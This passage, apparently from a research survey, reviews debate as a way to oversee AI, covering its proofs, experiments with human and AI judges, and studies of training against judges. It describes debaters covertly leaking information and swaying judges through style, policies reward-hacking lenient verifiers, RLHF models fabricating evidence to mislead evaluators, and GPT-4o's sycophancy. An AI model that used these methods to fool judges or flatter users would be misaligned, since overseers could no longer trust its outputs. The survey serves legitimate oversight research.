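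The method has two proven guarantees. An honest Alice can win against any opponent if she finds a stable argument and can work out whether each part is true. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. The method therefore errs on the side of safety, by rejecting some true claims that only unstable arguments support.

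The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she might still get away with lies on a few. Bob's winning strategy also has to change when Alice's does, which could make training harder. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.

Obtaining a stable argument is also difficult. One construction takes a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for each part of the argument, but the judge cannot verify that they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that a dishonest prover could supply pieces of evidence that pass every available check but tend to be wrong together. Its author does not work on debate and had not had the argument checked, but the concern is reasonable because shared errors weaken majority votes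 among AI judges in the same way.

### Forbidding fragile arguments

In the October 2026 paper that also gives the example of an AI social scientist, Li and colleagues replace the estimates with a limit on how fragile an argument may be. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption in her research paper. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says which papers are correct and support the assumption. Bob can then either show that her argument is more fragile than the limit allows, in which case she loses, or pick one of her statements for closer examination.

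If Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption and it is in fact unjustified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob does not need to know which ones, because if he picks a statement at random, it will be false at least 17/66 of the time, or about a quarter. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false statement is enough to create a false majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

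The examination can continue in the same way. Whether one paper is correct may depend on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. Bob picks one claim at each level, and a person judges the last. If the chance of following a false claim is a quarter at each of three levels, one run exposes the error with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it, since (63/64)¹⁹⁰ is about 0.05. Checking all 99³, or about 970,000, possible end points would take thousands of times as many human verdicts. The table shows how much these figures depend on the size of the majority.

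| Claims said to be true at each level | Fewest that must be false if the conclusion is false | Chance of picking a false one | Runs for 95% confidence over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | about 1/2 | about 22 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | about 1/4 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 1/50 | about 370,000 |

For other rules of combination, Bob calculates a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. He gives every claim a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, he can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or just under 4. If he picks claims in proportion to their weights, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, a false conclusion is exposed with probability at least

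$$\rho^{-d}.$$

The limit on ρ excludes many ordinary arguments. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its premises, one error would overturn it, and ρ is 99. Long mathematical proofs have this form, though a proof checker can often handle those. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions of human judgement, because people should distrust an argument that requires many uncertain verdicts to all be exactly right. But some true conclusions may be supported only by arguments of this kind, and Alice cannot win a debate about them under these rules.

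### The guarantee and its price

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best strategy whatever the opponent does. If Alice's answer is right, and she can find a sturdy argument for it and answer every question that arises in it, she always wins. If her answer is wrong, Bob can expose it by following the sampling rule, whatever she does. This holds for each question, not just on average, and Bob does not have to adapt his strategy to hers. The researchers expect this to make training more stable than under prover-estimator debate.

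A dominant strategy can still have only a small advantage. In the example, if Alice lies, she escapes detection in up to 63 of every 64 runs. If developers rewarded her after each run, honesty would win only slightly more often than lying. To increase that advantage, they would have to combine many runs into one reward or penalise exposed lies heavily.

The paper also proves that no other method can do much better with the same information. Suppose ρ is at least 4 at every point in a three-level argument, and the final questions are all different. Any method that reaches the right conclusion with probability 1 − *e* then needs at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ human verdicts. For 95% reliability, this is 0.9 × 64, or 58 verdicts, compared with about 190 for the protocol. This bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, and even if they can both see the whole argument.

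Both results treat the person as a *black box*, which researchers can question but not look inside. Some methods for verifying a program avoid this limit by using the program's code, but no such code is available for human judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that another assumption about people, or about what Alice cannot compute, might allow better protocols.

The results also depend on the judge being right about each final claim. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims at random, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs, since 0.99¹⁹⁰ is about 0.15. One loss would therefore no longer prove that she had lied. Asking several people about each final claim would reduce random errors, but not errors that most people share. If the 17 false papers all misuse a statistical test in a way that most judges accept, Bob can pick them repeatedly without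 exposing Alice.

### True statements that mislead

Even with perfect judges, debaters can choose which true statements lead to the correct verdict. Holland and colleagues argue that a debater could use this freedom for its own purposes. For example, an AI system defending a safe patch might choose evidence that also makes the reviewer distrust a competitor's software. The reviewer would be right about the patch but might later make a bad decision about the competitor.

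They model such a debater as trying to maximise

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi,$$

where Φ is success in the debate, Ψ is success at the hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. They then apply the model to doubly-efficient debate. Alice's probabilities do not have to be exact, because the judge tolerates errors smaller than 1/(4*d*), or 1 in 600 when *K* = 1. She can therefore push her estimates slightly in one direction without losing. The pattern reveals information about something unrelated to the question. Doubling the push makes this roughly four times as informative, and the information can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

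As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent check for small errors that persist across many rounds, though this gives the judge more work. They prove that information can leak through a debate that reaches the right verdict. They do not measure whether this would mislead a person, but they suggest a way to include a judge's beliefs in the model.

Presentation can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side in debates about detective stories a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, without changing the evidence in the story. This moved the verdicts of 369 human judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have a smaller effect. But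 training debaters to win would also select for styles that sway judges.

### Judges with the same blind spots

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and assurance that training explores enough possible behaviour.

Debaters influence which questions reach the judge, so a judge with a low average error rate can still be wrong often. Suppose the judge would get 100 of 10,000 possible questions wrong. That is a 1% error rate on random questions, but a debater who learns to steer every debate towards those 100 can make the judge wrong almost every time. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a rule against this. Before the debate, one debater, Bob, chooses a small share ε of all possible questions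 and may replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they are.

If the only questions were about the 99 papers and ε were 10%, Bob could change nine answers. An argument with 66 supporting papers would still have 57, a majority, while one with 55 would drop to 46 and fail. But if a debate could draw on a million questions, even an ε of 1% would let Bob change 10,000 answers, including all 99 that matter. A commenter on the proposal raised this difficulty with an example from computer science, and also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work,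 then lower it a little. This would set ε near the highest value that still allows progress, which may be less than the judges' actual error rate.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) suggests having a jury decide each debate. A jury helps when its members' errors are largely uncorrelated, but it can amplify a bias they share. If a debater finds a question that each of five jurors independently has a 60% chance of getting wrong, the majority has a 68% chance of getting it wrong, and a larger jury would do even worse. Voudouris therefore regards juries as only a partial remedy.

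In a related paper, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata leave open how juries should weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should talk to one another, and whether AI jurors should join them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested some of these choices in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58% to 64% when the judges were diverse, but not when they were similar. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The debaters in these tests argued for positions the researchers assigned. A debater trained to win could instead look for claims that even a diverse jury tends to get wrong.

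## Testing whether debate makes judges more accurate

The guarantees for debate assume that judges make few mistakes and that debaters find the right arguments. Experiments can measure how well debate works with real judges and today's AI models. The results depend heavily on the experiment's design, because debate looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative.

### How researchers build the test

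A typical test uses questions with two possible answers, one of which the researchers know is correct, so a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The researchers assign one answer to each of two debaters, often copies of the same AI model.

The judge needs to be at some disadvantage to the debaters, because debate can't make a judge more accurate if the judge already knows the answer. Some researchers give the debaters a text and show the judge only what they quote from it, so the debaters can help just by quoting the right passage. Others show everyone the same material but choose a judge with less knowledge or ability, so the debaters have to help the judge reason about it.

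Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, and more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* instead uses *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

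Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right claims and 70% of wrong ones. If the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 55\%.$$

In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, the same judge would be right 67.5% of the time if the consultant were right 75% of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 75% of the time. If judges were right 62% of the time after a debate, they would be more accurate than with the first kind of consultancy but less accurate than with open consultancy.

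The order of speaking matters too. In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each turn without seeing the other's, so researchers can show the judge the turns in either order. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker replies to the first and has the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with an AI judge. Sequential debates favoured the second speaker. Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If that holds for questions of fact, the debater with the right answer has an advantage whenever both debaters know which answer is right.

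Early results depended mainly on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about the QuALITY stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. More skilled debaters raised accuracy under debate and lowered it under consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and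 programming. Debate did not consistently do better on those tasks than letting the judge answer directly.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges often have an opinion before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman et al. (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19 without seeing the sources. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7% among sceptics.

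In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a similar experiment about less familiar facts. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government paid for research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. No expert checked the statements. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

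Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong answers, and they had written each false statement to fit the wrong answer. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. The table shows the share of right choices.

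| What judges did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – with the right general belief (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – with the wrong general belief (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
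| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement. Under consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 under debate.

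The 16-point gain partly reflects the low starting point. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had included so many people with wrong beliefs. Afterwards, 53 of the 92 were right, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. The debate group also finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups this small. The best evidence for debate is the direction in which people switched.

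Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After reading about the flight ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because accuracy was nearly the same as on the questions the debaters had argued about. But the data are also compatible with a difference of more than ten percentage points in either direction, so whether the benefit carries over remains unknown.

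### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested voting by reusing judgements from three of their experiments, forming groups of three people who had read debates on the same pair of statements. Individuals in those experiments were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a right majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

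Talking in small groups after the debate did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Developers with several judges would probably do better to collect their verdicts separately.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Before | After debate | Significant change? |
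|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

These models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add little. The debater defending the false statement could also persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

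To leave more room for debate to correct the AI judges, the researchers instructed them to hold either a right or a wrong general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall. It rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one, so the debates mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Such instructions only weakly imitate a human opinion. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and different models may have resolved this conflict in different ways.

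Having three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge by vote did not significantly improve accuracy either, and making them agree on an answer lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### A critic and a judge who checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a situation closer to training, in which a weaker model decides whether a stronger model's solution deserves a reward. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both argue their case, and the weaker model, acting as judge, decides whether the solution is right. The judge sees the problem and the whole solution, and neither debater has to defend a view it rejects. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same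 solution without a critic.

The researchers measured the judges with *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts nearly everything. For right solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + B + C},$$

where *A* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *B* the number of wrong ones it accepts, and *C* the number of right ones it rejects. A matching score measures how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is 74% accurate but scores 0.85 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge who accepts 70 of the right solutions and ten of the wrong ones scores 0.91 and 0.70, for a macro-F1 of 0.80.

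Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
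| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0. In the three successful pairs, debate made judges accept wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as they did without it. This is the more useful improvement for training, where accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a right one.

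Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as accurate as the judge alone, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, and five pairs are too few to rule out that capability alone explains the gains.

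Later speeches added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers also tried adding a second consultant on the programming problems, to check whether the benefit came from extra computation. The second consultant did not help the larger pair of Qwen models and made the smaller pair's judge less accurate. In these experiments, the benefit of debate came from a single independent criticism, like those CriticGPT gives human reviewers.

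The size of the benefit also depends on how well the judge does alone. When a judge as large as the debaters read the first pair's transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 under debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In every successful pair, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic. Developers who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict directly, without a judge. They need a judge in case the critic is misleading, but the experiment did not include critics that tried to mislead.

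### Style and order

Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's style in debates about four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect chosen because readers had found them the most suspicious. The judges had not read the story. Each debater presented facts from it, then made an argument and a rebuttal. Debaters were told they could offer new interpretations but not invent facts.

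The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. They made the text longer, added technical jargon, based it on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly framed it around the facts from the opening speech, which they call anchoring. They applied each manipulation equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. They ended up with 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

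| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The four effects are significant together but not individually. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain their whole effect. To put the 8.6 points in perspective, 67% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect when that speaker used the manipulation, compared with 50% when the opponent used it.

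Judges who had previously judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than those who had not, and familiarity with the particular manipulation made no difference to how often people followed it. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not. Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

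After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias. About 55% of those who saw a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who saw a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%), though some may have rejected it first and then called it biased. They were no more accurate than the others, which makes sense because the manipulated side was accusing the real culprit half the time.

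Attention to physical evidence looks more promising, but it clearly went with more accurate verdicts in only one of the four stories. In that story, about a stolen necklace, marks from pointed heels in the carpet gave the thief away, while the innocent suspect had large pockets that would have been convenient for stealing it. Of the judges who explained their verdict in that story by physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

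Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when the true accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, they kept the order fixed within each story, with the true accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, and the true accuser may have gone first in the easier ones. Showing each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

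### Why the results differ

People's final accuracy was not much higher in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in Liu and colleagues', though Carro and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. In Liu and colleagues' four plain debates, 37 of 72 people (51%) named the culprit, about what guessing would give, compared with 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict before the debate and had no consultancy group, so it is unclear whether their judges learned anything from the debates. They also used unusually tempting wrong answers.

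That choice may explain why the two studies disagree about confidence. Carro and colleagues' human judges who rated their confidence at 75 or higher after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same pool. If a wrong answer is designed to attract people, the most confident judges may be the ones who chose it, and giving them more weight would then make a vote less accurate.

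Rahman et al. and Carro et al. also differ on who benefits from debate. In Rahman et al., which used COVID-19 claims, debate helped judges with mainstream views more. In Carro et al., which used claims about unfamiliar technology, it helped people who started with the wrong belief more. People may be less willing to change their views about a pandemic they lived through than a guess about supersonic aircraft. This explanation is tentative because in Carro et al. the change was not statistically significant for either those who started with the right belief or those who started with the wrong one.

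For AI judges, whether debate improves accuracy probably depends most on the task. A judge can check a good criticism of a program by stepping through the code, or of a puzzle's rule by testing it against the examples, but it cannot work out by reasoning whether the United States banned supersonic flights. The debaters' roles also differed between studies. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas every debate in Carro and colleagues' study included a capable model arguing for something false. More capable judges also did better in most of the debate tests in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), while debaters with greater general ability were no more successful at misleading them.

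The choice of comparison explains some of the remaining disagreement. Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a mostly reliable model. In one study in *Confirmation bias*, the model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers didn't make them more accurate overall, but it did when the model was wrong. Showing judges both arguments could still be useful for training, because it reduces false positives.

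### A check to run first

Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before using debate to produce rewards. The company with the bug-fixing agent could do this by extending its trial run on patches with gold labels:

1. Have the critic and the judge assess the patches separately. If the critic is not clearly more accurate, debate will probably not help.
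2. Have separate groups of judges assess patches with only the agent's defence, with one added criticism, and with a full debate. Compare their rates of false positives with one another and with the critic's own.
3. Read a sample of the verdicts to see whether judges tested the critic's claims or merely repeated them.
4. Repeat the trial with some deliberately wrong criticisms, varying their length, style and position.

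Each group would need to judge about 350 faulty patches for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 40% to 30%. The earlier example had only 60. The company would also have to repeat the trial after training its debaters to win, because they may have learned new ways to persuade the judge.

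## Training against a judge without teaching the AI to fool it

A trial run measures how well a judge handles the outputs a policy produces before training. Training then shifts those outputs towards whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's error rates can rise even though the judge stays the same.

### Reward can rise while accuracy falls

Take again a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a policy that earns 1 for each accepted answer. If the policy is right 60% of the time, its average reward is

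$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

Suppose that after training it is right only 50% of the time, but its wrong answers have become so plausible that the judge accepts 80% of them. Its average reward is now

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85.$$

Developers who watch only the reward would see a large improvement. The wrong answers do not have to be that plausible. At 50% accuracy, the policy earns a reward above 0.66 once the judge accepts more than 42% of its wrong answers.

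The incentive to be right also shrinks as the judge accepts more wrong answers. At first, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the expected reward by 0.6. Once the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, it raises the expected reward by only 0.1.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this drift in language models that solved school mathematics problems and judged their own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou made the models answer without showing their reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training on its own verdicts, one model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between approval rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can grow largest when a model is weak at its task. When the same model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 percentage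 points.

Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. Even when Zhou required judges from three model families to approve unanimously, 55% of the wrong answers passed. When Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, so it is of little use for work beyond the judge's ability.

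Some judges are harder to fool than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained the same policy against several imperfect checkers while an exact checker measured the true score of every output. With one overly lenient checker, the reported score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With a language model as judge, the true score rose to 0.87, about the same as when the policy trained on the exact checker. The researchers conclude that a policy exploits a checker's leniency only when the checker is lenient towards behaviour the policy can reach.

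### Which mistakes a policy finds first

Some AI judges accept absurd answers to mathematics problems, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predicted which of these tricks a policy would exploit first. If the policy writes *N* answers per training step, a trick earns an average of

$$N \times p \times f$$

rewards per step, where *p* is the share of answers that use the trick and *f* is the judge's false positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards. Another that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one, so the first trick should spread sooner.

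A trick took over in 12 of the main training runs, and each time it was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. The trick that the judge accepted most often took over in only six of those runs. But the researchers had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on them. The original policy had used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and when the researchers planted none, no trick took over within 300 steps. The experiment supports the formula but does not show how often such tricks emerge naturally.

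All the takeovers happened on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, and that answer uses a trick, it gets a weight of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each of the six gets about 0.5. A trick therefore has the most influence on problems that the policy rarely solves honestly.

### Human evaluators after RLHF

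A good argument can fool people, even though they would not accept a lone bracket as an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model answered two-choice questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to the general preferences of chatbot users.

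In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators usually tried each program on two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

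| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 for programming. The researchers calculated this rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their feedback showed that the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote less readable programs that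 still passed the evaluators' tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that flaws in the training setup may explain much of this. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward model could score the argument only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

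They then repaired the setup for the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on using Llama 2 or having it answer without reasoning first.

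Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether training made the repaired policy's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, more convincing to people. They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, although that model had no access to the story either. For programming, they mainly inspected the code and data. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

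Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They said that people with little time cannot check a long text, and that human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole story either. They also said that training software commonly cuts texts short. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices and that the earlier judges had other sources of information.

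The human results are still evidence of what can happen when the reward depends only on persuasion, a realistic danger when evaluators cannot check the work. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the policy and the reward model both have the relevant facts, which most developers would try to provide.

### The GPT-4o update

A policy can also learn to please its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

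OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of past conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

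OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to add such a test, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

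OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". However, OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so its account does not show how much of the problem came from the new signal. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has caused such problems in practice, but distinguish it from RLHF with hired raters.

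### Training with an opponent

In tests without training, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training is a harder test, because the policy and the critic both adapt to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems:

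1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, writes a short criticism of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times. If six verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
4. Training improves the model in both roles, while the judge stays frozen.

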